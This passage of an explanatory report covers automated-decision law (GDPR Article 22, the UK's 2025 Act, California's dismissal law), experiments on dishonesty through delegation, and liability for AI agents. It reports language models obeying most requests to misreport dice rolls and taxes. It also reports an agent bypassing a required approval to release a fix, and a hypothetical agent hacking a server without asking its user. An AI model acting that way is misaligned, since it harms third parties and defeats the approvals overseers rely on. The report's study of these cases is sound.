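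The judgment also makes it harder to avoid the rule by pointing to a bank employee's involvement. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* points out that the result did not depend on whether bank employees took part, because they followed the score in almost every case. But the court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the rule to apply. A lender that gives the score the same weight as income and rent may fall outside the ruling, even if the score determines the outcome in many of its cases.

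In *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, Boardman and Lölfing see a credit agency as making an automated decision when lenders rely heavily on its scores. The agency then needs its own exception to the rule, which is awkward because it usually has no contract with the applicant. It therefore has a strong incentive to persuade lenders to treat the score as one factor among several.

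### An explanation she can use

In February 2025 a second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, settled how much a company has to explain. A mobile-phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company might meet this requirement by showing how far different data would have changed the result, but not by just handing over a complicated formula.

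The woman seeking a car loan might therefore learn that she would have passed with one fewer credit card. If she closed one of her cards a year ago, she has found the mistake and can prove it. But if the agency's data are right, she cannot tell from the explanation whether counting credit cards that way is fair. An agency could also choose to report the most innocuous of several changes that would have reversed the result.

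A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed material to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the secret against the customer's right to know. The authority or court therefore gets more information than the customer does, and has some chance of finding a fault that affects other people too.

### The nominal reviewer

Under the EU guidelines, a bank cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each refusal as a formality. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

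The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this approach to Uber in 2023. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over alleged fraud and said its staff in Kraków had reviewed the cases. The court found the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic, so the drivers kept their rights under Article 22.

Most cases will be harder to judge because a low override rate does not show whether a reviewer is checking carefully, as with the radiologists who usually agreed with their AI. A regulator could ask how long she spends on each file and whether she has information that the software lacks. It could also add plainly wrong refusals to her queue to see whether she stops them.

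The rule can leave people worse off when human review is mediocre. If a loan officer's hurried but genuine reading of a file counts as meaningful review, the bank's decision is no longer solely automated, and the applicant loses her right under Article 22 to demand a fresh look. She might then be less protected than if software alone had refused her. She can still request her data and have them corrected, and the ICO notes that extensive automated profiling requires an impact assessment even if a person makes the final decision.

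### The AI Act's duty of oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI to build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary training and authority. The Act lists credit scoring and recruitment as high-risk uses.

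These requirements generally don't include having a person approve each decision. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, where two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A bank could comply with Article 14 by having trained staff monitor its loan software, but still make decisions that count as solely automated under the GDPR. It would then need to meet both sets of requirements.

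These duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring. In June, the Council gave final approval to delaying them until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Commission had argued that companies needed technical standards that were not ready. The delay does not affect Article 22, so any weakening of that rule matters more until the new duties start.

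### Britain's new rule

Britain kept the GDPR, including Article 22, when it left the EU. In 2021 a government taskforce proposed scrapping the article because it thought the rule was confusing and held back useful automation. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes a milder change, replacing Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. These took effect in February 2026.

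British organisations may now make most significant decisions by software alone, without meeting one of the three exceptions. They still need a lawful ground for using the data, and the old restrictions largely remain for sensitive data. Organisations must tell people about the decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention if they ask for it. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", which writes the regulators' test into law.

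The woman seeking a car loan would notice little difference, because a bank relying on the contract exception already owed her most of these safeguards. The change matters more to a credit agency. If British courts follow the SCHUFA judgment, the agency could rely on its legitimate interests, as long as hers do not outweigh them, instead of needing her consent or a contract with her.

Relaxing the rule makes the law clearer, and companies no longer have to argue about whether automation is strictly necessary. It also removes one reason to employ a reviewer who has no real role in the decision. While Parliament was debating the bill, Open Rights Group, a British campaign group, objected that it shifted the burden to individuals, who would have to discover and challenge bad decisions themselves.

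Ministers can also specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. They could use this power to rule out rubber-stamping, but they could also use it to approve a weak form of review, and people would then lose the safeguards. Parliament must approve such regulations but cannot amend them as it can a bill.

### The Commission's proposal

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU rules on data, privacy and AI. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, it would change Article 22 in two ways. The article would state when automated decisions are permitted instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. A company could also treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision.

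The second change would settle the argument between the bank and its applicant in the bank's favour. The bank would still have to show that it needed a credit decision in order to lend, but not that it needed software to make one. The Commission's main justification is legal certainty. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) gives a projected saving of €5 billion by 2029, but that figure is for the whole package, which also covers cookie banners and data sharing, so it does not show how much Article 22 costs.

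The first change would reword Article 22 but keep the same three exceptions. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the article is a prohibition, which a company can break even if nobody complains. In a joint opinion in February 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor expressed concern that the new wording would soften this prohibition. According to Lexgo, they wanted the text to keep a prohibition in principle and state that individuals can invoke it themselves. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, reports that they welcomed the aim of clarifying the rule.

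Member states then retreated from part of the plan. EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, welcomed an early Council compromise in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because it appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22. The Council of the EU's later draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again amended the article but restored the "right not to be subject" wording. Its preamble still appears to let a company automate a contractual decision that a person could make. If that survives, banks will find the main exception to the right much easier to use, although applicants will still formally have the right.

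The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The accounts of its GDPR changes in the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* and Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) do not mention Article 22. Talks with the European Parliament will start once its members agree their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. The original Article 22 therefore still applied throughout the EU in November 2026.

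### California and the automated dismissal

California has moved in the other direction. On 30 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed a law that stops employers from disciplining or dismissing employees solely on the output of an automated system. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*.

If an employer relies "primarily" on such a system, a person must corroborate the result. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that the reviewer can use the information behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel records and witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot confirm the output, the employer cannot use it. The employee must receive a notice that the employer relied mainly on software, and can ask for a description of the data it used about her.

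National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee as a chronic absentee. A reviewer then checks her file and finds that she was on protected leave. Centrelink's officers did something similar before Robodebt, when they had to get pay records before raising a debt. A duty to find evidence is easier to check than a duty to be meaningfully involved, because an inspector can ask to see what the reviewer found.

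The new law is narrow. It doesn't cover hiring, promotion or independent contractors, so a Californian driver who works as a contractor would not get the protection that Uber's drivers won in Amsterdam. Newsom vetoed a broader version in 2025. Elletson (2025) reports in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* that he thought it imposed unfocused notice requirements even on businesses with innocuous tools.

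### Review before or after

Britain's law relies on people to challenge automated decisions afterwards, while California's requires a check before anyone loses a job. Reviewing decisions afterwards has advantages, because the reviewer reads far fewer files, so she can spend longer on each, and she hears from the person concerned. A reviewer who checks decisions beforehand often has only the data that the software used.

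An invented example shows what this depends on. A bank's software refuses 2,000 loan applications a month, 100 of them wrongly. An officer who spends 90 seconds on each refusal needs 50 hours, and catches 10 of the 100 mistakes. In the same 50 hours, she could give 100 applicants a half-hour review each. Suppose these longer reviews correct 80% of the mistakes that reach her. Let q be the share of wrongly refused applicants who ask for a review, s the share of their cases she corrects, and c the share she would have caught beforehand. Reviewing afterwards corrects more mistakes when

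q × s > c

Here q must exceed 0.10 / 0.80, or 12.5%. If 30 of the 100 ask, she corrects 24 mistakes. If only five ask, she corrects four, so the bank would have done better to keep the quick check.

It is largely unknown how many people demand human intervention under Article 22, because the GDPR does not require companies to report how often people do so or how often they succeed. Figures from American health insurance are discouraging. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, found that patients appealed fewer than 1% of the in-network claims that insurers on the federal marketplace denied in 2023. The insurers reversed about 44% of the denials that patients appealed, so the low number of appeals does not show that the other denials were right. The appeal rate for automated loan decisions could be quite different, since people rather than software decided many of the insurance claims,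 and patients may have had little reason to contest small bills or correct refusals.

A loan applicant may find it easier to try another bank than to argue with the first. But if every bank buys its scores from the same agency, a mistake in her score will affect her next application too. A company could get more requests for human review by putting a review button and the main reason for the refusal next to the decision. It could also publish how many people used the button and how many had the decision changed in their favor.

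Challenges also reveal the software's wrongful refusals more often than its wrongful approvals. An applicant who gets a loan she cannot afford has no reason to complain at the time, so a bank would still need to check random samples of both approvals and refusals. When it found a mistake that affected many people, it would have to correct every case, including those nobody had challenged.

The timing of human review also matters. A bank can reverse a loan refusal a week later with little harm, unless the applicant needed the loan to buy a car for a new job. But someone who loses her wages or benefits may miss the rent before a reviewer reads her case. A law could let software make such a decision but delay its effect until she has had time to object and a person has answered any objection. That would protect people who object in time, but those who never open the letter would still need somebody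 to check the decision before the money stops.

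## Experiments on how delegating to machines changes honesty and blame

Rules like Article 22 protect people affected by automated decisions, but automation can also affect the people who use it. Someone who delegates a task to software may ask it to do things they would not do themselves, and others may blame them less when something goes wrong. Economists and psychologists have tested both possibilities in experiments with small sums of money. There is fairly strong evidence that people cheat more through a machine, at least when they instruct it in certain ways. The evidence that using a machine lets people escape blame is weaker and partly contradictory.

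### Reporting dice through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments, starting with a standard test of honesty. Participants saw ten die rolls and reported each number, earning one US cent per point reported, whatever the die showed. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

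In the first study, 597 Americans recruited online either reported die rolls themselves or had a simple program report them. The researchers randomly gave each delegator one of three ways to instruct the program. Some wrote a rule for each face of the die, such as "if it shows 1, report 1". Others chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from, which were honest, sometimes inflated or all sixes. The rest set a seven-step dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

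| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls herself | 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules | about 75% |
| Chose example reports | about 50% |
| Set a general goal | about 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, gave almost the same results, although delegation was voluntary and only about half of those offered a program used it. Participants in the first study could not choose whether to delegate, so dishonest people seeking out the machine cannot explain its results.

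The researchers counted any dial setting other than full accuracy as cheating, so the 15% figure doesn't distinguish people who moved the dial one step from people who wanted ten sixes. But the pattern also held when they compared the reported totals, and when they relabelled the ends of the dial "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit".

### Asking for profit instead of a lie

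To cheat with explicit rules, a participant has to write something like "if it shows 1, report 6", which she can hardly describe as anything but an instruction to lie. With the dial, she only asks for profit. The program sets a target between 35 and 60 and changes reports at random until they add up to it, so she gets the extra money without choosing a false number herself.

Köbis and colleagues think this makes cheating morally easier, because she can tell herself or others that she merely set a goal. Nobody in these studies could punish cheating, so the excuse probably mattered most to participants' opinion of themselves. The explanation fits the honesty rates, but the researchers also asked participants about feelings such as guilt and found no clear pattern. Participants may have cheated partly because they took the dial's "maximize profit" setting as a sign that cheating was acceptable.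 Deniability also doesn't explain why honesty fell from 95% to 75% among people who wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected.

Companies often give software such goals. Köbis and colleagues mention ride-hailing algorithms that were set to maximise profit and urged drivers to relocate, which artificially created surge pricing. A delegator can even avoid giving an instruction by choosing an agent based on its record. In another experiment, participants who saw agents' past reports preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

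### People who refuse and models that comply

In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, one set for a human agent and one for a language model. About a quarter asked for some cheating, a similar share to that with explicit rules, and they did not ask for significantly more from the machine than from the human. How people instructed the machine therefore mattered more than the fact that it was a machine.

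The researchers paid 975 people to carry out the instructions, with a bonus for each report that matched what the delegator wanted. When told to cheat fully, about half of these human agents refused, although refusing cost them money. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of such requests, and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79%.

The fourth study replaced the dice with a tax return. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then had to declare it and pay a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. The models now obeyed about 60% of requests to declare nothing. Across the dice and tax tasks, human agents obeyed roughly 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating. This time the 695 delegators asked for slightly more cheating from machines than from human agents. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of income and human agents to declare 85.0%.

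An employee who refuses a dishonest order protects other people, even if nobody hired her as a safeguard. An organisation that replaces her with software loses that protection unless it builds in a substitute. Köbis and colleagues tried three warnings:

- a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity
- a specific reminder that inaccurate reporting is dishonest
- a flat prohibition, "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances"

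The researchers put each warning either in the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model) or at the end of the delegator's message. GPT-4, the oldest model, became mostly honest with all six combinations of warning and placement. In the dice task, the other three models became mostly honest only with the flat prohibition at the end of the message. In the tax task, the milder warnings also worked at the end of the message, except with Llama.

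A delegator who wants to cheat will not add the prohibition herself. A company could add it automatically, but it would have to predict which dishonest act to forbid in each task. The general reminder would be far easier to use everywhere, but it was much less reliable.

All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and their makers have since released newer ones, so these compliance rates do not describe current systems. The dial results should stay relevant longer because they come from people instructing very simple programs.

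### Passing an unfair choice to another person

People delegated to other people to avoid blame long before they had software. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured how well this works in experiments with 920 students in Zurich. The students played in groups of four, and the first player decided how to divide 20 points. Each point was worth three Swiss francs in most versions. A fair split gave everyone five points. An unfair split gave nine each to the first and second players and one each to the two receivers.

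In some versions the first player could pass the decision to the second, who could not refuse it. A randomly chosen receiver could then give up one point to take up to seven from the other players. Receivers stated in advance what they would do in each situation. The table shows the average number of points they took after an unfair split.

| Who made the unfair choice | Taken from the first player | Taken from the second player |
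|---|---|---|
| First player | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Second player, after the first delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |

Delegating spared first players most of the punishment, and many of them seem to have expected this. When receivers could punish, 56% of first players delegated, compared with 17% when receivers could not. In a version with ten rounds, receivers did not learn to punish delegators more, and the share of first players who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

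Delegating was also the most profitable choice. About 40% of second players chose the unfair split, and receivers took only 0.24 points from a delegator when the result was fair. A delegator could therefore expect

0.6 × (5 − 0.24) + 0.4 × (9 − 1.31) = 5.93 points

She could expect 4.80 from choosing the fair split herself and 4.73 from choosing the unfair one.

Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that people assign responsibility according to how much each player raised the chance of the bad result. Suppose a receiver expects a 30% chance of an unfair split before anyone acts. The first player raises it to 40% by delegating, and the second player raises it to 100% by choosing the unfair split. The delegator caused 10 of the 70 percentage points, so she bears a seventh of the responsibility. This measure predicted punishment better than measures based on the players' payoffs or intentions.

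### Replacing the human delegate

In another version, the first player could delegate only to a computerised die with a 40% chance of choosing the unfair split. Bartling and Fischbacher's measure assigns no responsibility to chance, so a delegator who raised the risk of an unfair split would bear all the responsibility for it. Receivers took 2.98 points from her when the die produced an unfair split, but 4.64 when she chose it herself. They took only 0.68 from the second player, who had done nothing, so some of the blame was assigned to no one.

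People usually delegate to software because they expect it to do the job well, whereas a die has no skill. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested a more capable delegate with 149 participants at a German university. Each participant solved ten visual puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's bonus. The delegate was another person for 76 of them and an algorithm that made mistakes as often as the participants did for the other 73. The person whose bonus was at stake could raise or lower the delegator's pay by up to €4.

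Even after a failure, people on average added to the delegator's pay, so punishment mostly meant a smaller reward. In the algorithm group, they gave €1.30 if the algorithm had failed and €0.85 if the participant's own work had, a statistically significant difference. In the human-delegate group, they gave €0.83 if the delegate had failed and €0.73 if the participant had, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

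Feier and colleagues conclude that a machine may protect a delegator better than a person does. But they tested each group separately, and to show that machines protect more, they needed to compare the 44-cent advantage in one group with the 10-cent advantage in the other. Their published p-values imply a p-value of about 0.2 for that comparison, so the difference could well be due to chance. Participants also did not exploit the leniency. They delegated to the algorithm 56% of the time and to a person 46% of the time, which is not a significant difference. They delegated mainly when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles.

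In Zurich a human delegate took most of the blame, but in Germany a human delegate made no significant difference. Differences between the tasks may explain this. The Zurich delegate knowingly took money from the receivers, who could punish her for it. The German delegate made an honest mistake, and the person who lost money could adjust only the delegator's pay.

In an earlier experiment by Gogoll and Uhl, by contrast, observers rewarded people who delegated to a human more than those who delegated to a computer, whatever the outcome. Using a machine can apparently look careless or excusable, depending on the setting.

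In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) asked deciders how responsible they felt. Someone deciding alone could take 6 points and leave a recipient 1, or split the points 5 each. In the shared versions, if both deciders chose the unequal split, they got 6 each and the recipient got 1; otherwise all three got 5. The second decider was either a person or a computer that chose the unequal split as often as people had.

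Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) report that people chose selfishly more often when they shared a decision with a computer than when they decided alone, much as they did with a human partner. Participants felt no less responsible or guilty with a computer than with a person. Sharing a decision with a computer thus seems to be about as good an excuse for selfishness as sharing it with a person, even though either decider could have prevented the unequal split. The finding about responsibility differs from that of an earlier conference paper, Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017), which reported a strong effect.

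Other experiments give mixed results on whether delegating to machines makes people more selfish. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, about 35% of people dividing $10 with a stranger chose to involve ChatGPT, although this took much longer, and they gave significantly less. They may have been less generous to begin with. By contrast, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that delegation made people more cooperative in a game where a group shares the risk of a loss. Delegators may behave better when they also stand to lose from a bad result.

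### An overseer with one option

A person who monitors a machine may also feel less responsible if its design leaves her nothing to decide. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people recruited online watch videos of ten drone flights. When the drone got into trouble, the participant had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen showed six actions, but a simulated AI disabled those it judged unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available. On the last flight, every action led to a crash.

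Participants with only one available action felt much less responsible for the crash than the others, and felt they had understood less and contributed less to it. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. The AI improved accuracy only when it left participants a single action, which took away their choice.

Chiodo and colleagues call an overseer who can only accept or reject one action a trivial monitor. Participants with only one available action rejected it in about 3% of decisions. They did not hold the developer significantly more responsible to make up for their own reduced role, and their view of the AI's responsibility changed much less than their view of their own. A company that relies on such an overseer to feel answerable may therefore have no one who feels answerable.

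The study measured how responsible overseers felt, not how much others would blame them. An employer or a court could still put the overseer in a moral crumple zone. A company could also exploit the result by adding a useless second option, so that its staff keep feeling responsible without gaining any control. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices".

### Holding the delegator to the outcome

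Delegated responsibility is meant to make the person who answers for a system more careful. It can deter her only if she expects others to hold her responsible for what the system does, not just for the wording of her instructions. If an investigator must find an order to cheat, someone who set a dial to "maximize profit" has little to fear. A better rule would hold her responsible for the kinds of result she could foresee, which would also leave less room for a responsibility gap.

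The Zurich figures show how much this could matter. If receivers had taken 4.27 points from a delegator after any unfair split, as they did when she chose it herself, delegating would have been worth

0.6 × (5 − 0.24) + 0.4 × (9 − 4.27) = 4.75 points

That is slightly less than the 4.80 for choosing fairly, so delegating would no longer have left the delegator better off. Weak punishment is a bigger problem when the machine is obedient. If the machine always chose the unfair split and receivers took only 2.98 points, as they did after an unfair die roll, the delegator would keep about six points.

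The delegator must also expect someone to trace the result to her. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person, and an organisation could keep both the instruction and the actions that followed. But records deter no one if the people affected have no practical way to question whoever is in charge, as with Robodebt. Insurance can also weaken deterrence if the insurer pays and the delegator loses nothing.

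The design of the controls could help prevent problems. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance, and always letting people do the task themselves. In both the dice and tax studies, 74% of delegators said they would prefer to do it themselves in future. A company could also show a delegator some of the reports her chosen setting would produce and require her to approve them, including any false numbers she could otherwise avoid seeing.

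Holding people responsible for outcomes may punish a careful delegator for a failure she could not have prevented. An organisation that punished every bad result equally would discourage useful automation and give people a reason to hide mistakes. The organisation could instead reduce the penalty for someone who tested the system, monitored it and reported the failure promptly.

This goes somewhat beyond what the experiments tested. A participant in the dice task could gain at most 25 cents by cheating, and most of the tasks were one-off encounters between strangers. A manager might gain a bonus or lose her career, and her colleagues would learn how she uses the software. The participants were mostly American internet users or students in Switzerland and Germany. Cheating in the dice task predicts some dishonesty elsewhere, such as fare-dodging, but that does not show how an official would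 run a benefits system.

None of these experiments told delegators in advance exactly what they would pay if the machine behaved badly. Researchers could test deterrence by repeating the dial experiment with random audits. They would warn one group that anyone who asks for cheating will pay a fine, and another that anyone whose program reports false numbers will pay one. If people are using a vague goal as an excuse, the second warning should make them more honest than the first.

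## AI agents that act without approval, and who answers for them

In the honesty experiments, people gave a machine one small task at a time. An AI agent has much more freedom because it chooses its own series of actions to reach a goal. It may log in to accounts, write and run code, send messages and spend money, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. Companies already use agents for programming, customer service and office work. Since nobody can approve every action, developers are looking for ways to limit agents in advance, while lawyers and legislators disagree about who should pay when one causes harm anyway.

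### Why people can't approve every step

Suppose the owner of a small hotel asks an agent to buy 40 mattresses for no more than $20,000. The agent might take 300 steps, such as opening web pages, comparing prices, emailing suppliers and filling in order forms. If the owner spent 20 seconds approving each step, the approvals would take 100 minutes, and the agent would stop whenever she left her desk. She could probably have ordered the mattresses herself in that time.

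Approving each step would not give her much control either, because a single email rarely shows whether the whole plan is sensible. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, warns that people struggle to spot errors in an agent's long chains of reasoning. People who receive too many approval requests start approving them by habit.

AI agents become harder to supervise as their number grows. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that studies AI companies' models, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that agents act so fast and in such volume that detailed human supervision is often impossible (Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, 2026). Companies therefore rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

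### Limits set in advance

The main alternative is to let an agent act alone within limits that a person sets beforehand. The hotel owner could give her agent a payment card with a $20,000 limit, keep it out of guests' records and end its access after a week. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes further limits that software can check each time an agent tries to use something. For example, the owner could allow purchases only in certain countries, limit how many times the job is passed from one agent to another, or require two of her three managers to agree.

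She could also require approval for important steps. If the agent needs approval only for single purchases above $500, it can make 40 purchases of $480 each and spend $19,200 without asking, so she also needs a threshold for the total. Whether a step can be undone matters as well as its price, because an email costs nothing to send but nobody can take it back.

IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, suggests that a company whose staff review an agent's purchases once a week could negotiate a right to cancel them within that week. The paper also gives an example of an agent that had fixed a software bug but needed the head of engineering's permission to release the fix. He was off work in another time zone, and the agent found a workaround and released the fix without his permission. An approval rule is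 therefore reliable only if a system outside the agent's control enforces it.

If something goes wrong, investigators need to know whose agent it was. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which ties an agent to the person responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent temporary permissions. A digital credential identifies both the owner and the agent. It expires at a set time, and the owner can revoke it earlier.

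US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* describes a draft that would have the Federal Trade Commission keep a register of agent providers, partly to help establish who owns an agent. The draft would also require agents to act like fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*.

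Some agents may have no traceable owner. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) imagines an automated newsletter that goes on collecting subscriptions and paying its bills after the record of its owner is lost. He would give ownership of such a program to whoever first gained access to it and took custody, and have the government pay them a bounty if the program was not worth owning. The program would then have an owner, but this leaves open who pays for the harm it has already done. Few people would come forward if they became liable for that harm, but without that liability the victims might get nothing.

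### Google DeepMind's framework

Tomašev and colleagues combine many of these limits in a proposed framework for passing work between people and agents, but they do not report any trial of it.

Whoever delegates a task first considers how much damage a failure could do, how easily someone could check the result and whether anyone could undo it. They then divide the task until someone can check the result of each part. For example, "find 40 double mattresses with fire-safety certificates for at most $450 each" is specific enough to check, unlike "choose good mattresses".

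Agents or people then bid for each piece of work. The contract sets out what the winner may do, how often the winner must report, how the other side will check the result, and the penalty if the winner breaches it. Payment can stay in escrow until the work passes its check.

An agent may have standing permission for routine, reversible actions. For high-stakes actions, such as operating critical infrastructure, it gets access only for the specific task and, where appropriate, only after a person approves. An agent that delegates part of its job may pass on only the permissions that part requires. The agent arranging delivery could therefore see the hotel's address but not use its payment card. If monitoring software detects suspicious behaviour, it cancels permissions for every agent in the chain.

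Tomašev and colleagues also want the remaining approvals to be more than a formality. The interface could let routine steps through but require the reviewer to justify her decision when the agent's confidence is low or something unexpected happens. They warn that a reviewer without real control might otherwise be there only to absorb liability, a position known as a "moral crumple zone".

### How responsibility passes down a chain

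Suppose the hotel's agent hires a purchasing service's agent, which hires a delivery firm's agent. The delivery agent sends the mattresses to the wrong town, and the hotel loses $3,000 in bookings. Under the framework, the hotel claims from the purchasing service, because the hotel has no contract with the delivery firm. The service cannot excuse itself by blaming the firm, but it can try to recover the money from the firm. The service must also check the firm's work and give the hotel a signed record of the check.

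The hotel owner cannot audit every agent in a long chain. The framework therefore includes "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and get new authority from the person who set the task. A permanent record of who delegated what to whom would let investigators trace a failure.

This could work well for companies that have contracts with one another and enough money to pay. But an agent has only the money someone gives it, so its promise to accept liability is worth only what the company behind it can pay. If the delivery firm is bankrupt, the purchasing service bears the loss, and if the service is bankrupt too, the hotel does. Deposits would help only if they were large enough to cover the loss. The paper's example of a bid has a 50-cent bond on a $5 job, which would be too little to pay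 for shipping a mattress.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that signed payment permissions could cap the financial loss from a failed task. The hotel could then lose no more than $20,000 on mattresses, but it could still lose far more if the agent deleted its booking records. The chain of contracts also doesn't protect outsiders. If the delivery agent broke into a stranger's server to look for an address, the stranger would have no contract with anyone in the chain.

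Checks cost money too, and Tomašev and colleagues worry that only some people could end up able to afford safety. They want minimum standards that no one can skip to save time or money. Existing technology falls short of their design. For example, MCP, a popular standard for connecting AI models to other software, has no built-in way to limit an agent to some of a tool's functions, and it does not deal with liability.

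### Air Canada and its chatbot

Legal responsibility is easier to assign when one company runs the software and misleads its own customer. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* describes how Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares in 2022. The chatbot wrongly told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, and the airline refused to give him the discount.

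Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity that was responsible for its own words. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

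The case is good evidence that a company cannot escape liability by blaming its software. It is weaker evidence about agents, because the chatbot only answered a question and Moffatt made the purchase himself. The defendant was also obvious, the customer had relied on a false statement, and the loss was small and easy to calculate.

### Tschider's humans outside the loop

Charlotte Tschider, a law professor at Loyola University Chicago, wants liability to fall on the people who design, train and test a system and select its data. In *Humans Outside the Loop* (2024), she argues that they have far more influence over the system's safety than the person supervising it. They are "outside the loop" because they take no part in individual decisions, even when someone else approves each one.

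Like Green, Tschider warns that makers can use a human in the loop to shift blame for a faulty system. The maker benefits most when the injured person is also the user who was supervising the system, because a minority of US states deny compensation to anyone even partly to blame for their own injury. Contracts can limit the maker's liability further, and if a system is too complex to explain, it is harder to prove what went wrong.

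She proposes a statute with duties covering design, testing, governance and later review, and a right for individuals to sue. The statute suits agents well in one respect, because a user who does not see an agent's steps cannot supervise it well. Makers can still blame the user for her instructions or for giving the agent too much access, and sometimes they will be right. If the hotel owner tells her agent to get the mattresses by any means necessary, she should answer for some of what follows.

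It is also hard to decide who should be liable when no one reviewed an agent's decision. One company may train the model, another build its tools, and a third sell the finished agent. IMDA notes that the companies with the most influence over the model know the least about how customers will use it. Britain's law on self-driving cars avoids this problem by requiring a responsible company to be named before the car goes on the road, but most agents are not covered by an equivalent rule.

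### Whether existing law is enough

IMDA's paper summarises discussions among more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, who considered how the law would apply to a hypothetical case. Alice asks her AI agent to book a popular class when registration opens at midnight, having told it to ask her before doing anything sensitive. The server that holds her details is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into it. The break-in causes more downtime for the cloud company and exposes other customers' documents, which identity thieves then use. The agent's recorded reasoning shows that it would normally have asked Alice first, but didn't because she was asleep and the class might have filled up.

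Each party has some control and a plausible defence.

| Party | What it controls | Its defence |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests and warnings | It had no close relationship with the victims |
| Maker of the browser tool | The software that clicks and types | The tool worked as intended |
| Seller of the assistant | The agent's design and approval features | It warned that the agent might act unexpectedly |
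| Alice | Her instructions and the access she grants | She told the agent to ask first |
| Cloud company | Its own security | It took the industry's standard precautions |

Most of the group thought that existing law, such as contract and negligence law, could handle many cases involving agents, perhaps with some adaptation. Courts generally ask whether a company could have foreseen the type of harm, not exactly how it would happen. For example, a company that lets an agent trade can foresee financial losses, even if it does not foresee the agent stealing from other users' accounts. Some members added that everyone already knows agents are unpredictable, so anyone who builds or uses one accepts that risk.

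American law offers some support for this view. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the US law firm Dickinson Wright, explains that an influential summary of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. A company can also be bound by a contract its software made, even if no person reviewed the contract. Victims can sue for negligence if the company should have known the agent was risky and did not use reasonable safeguards.

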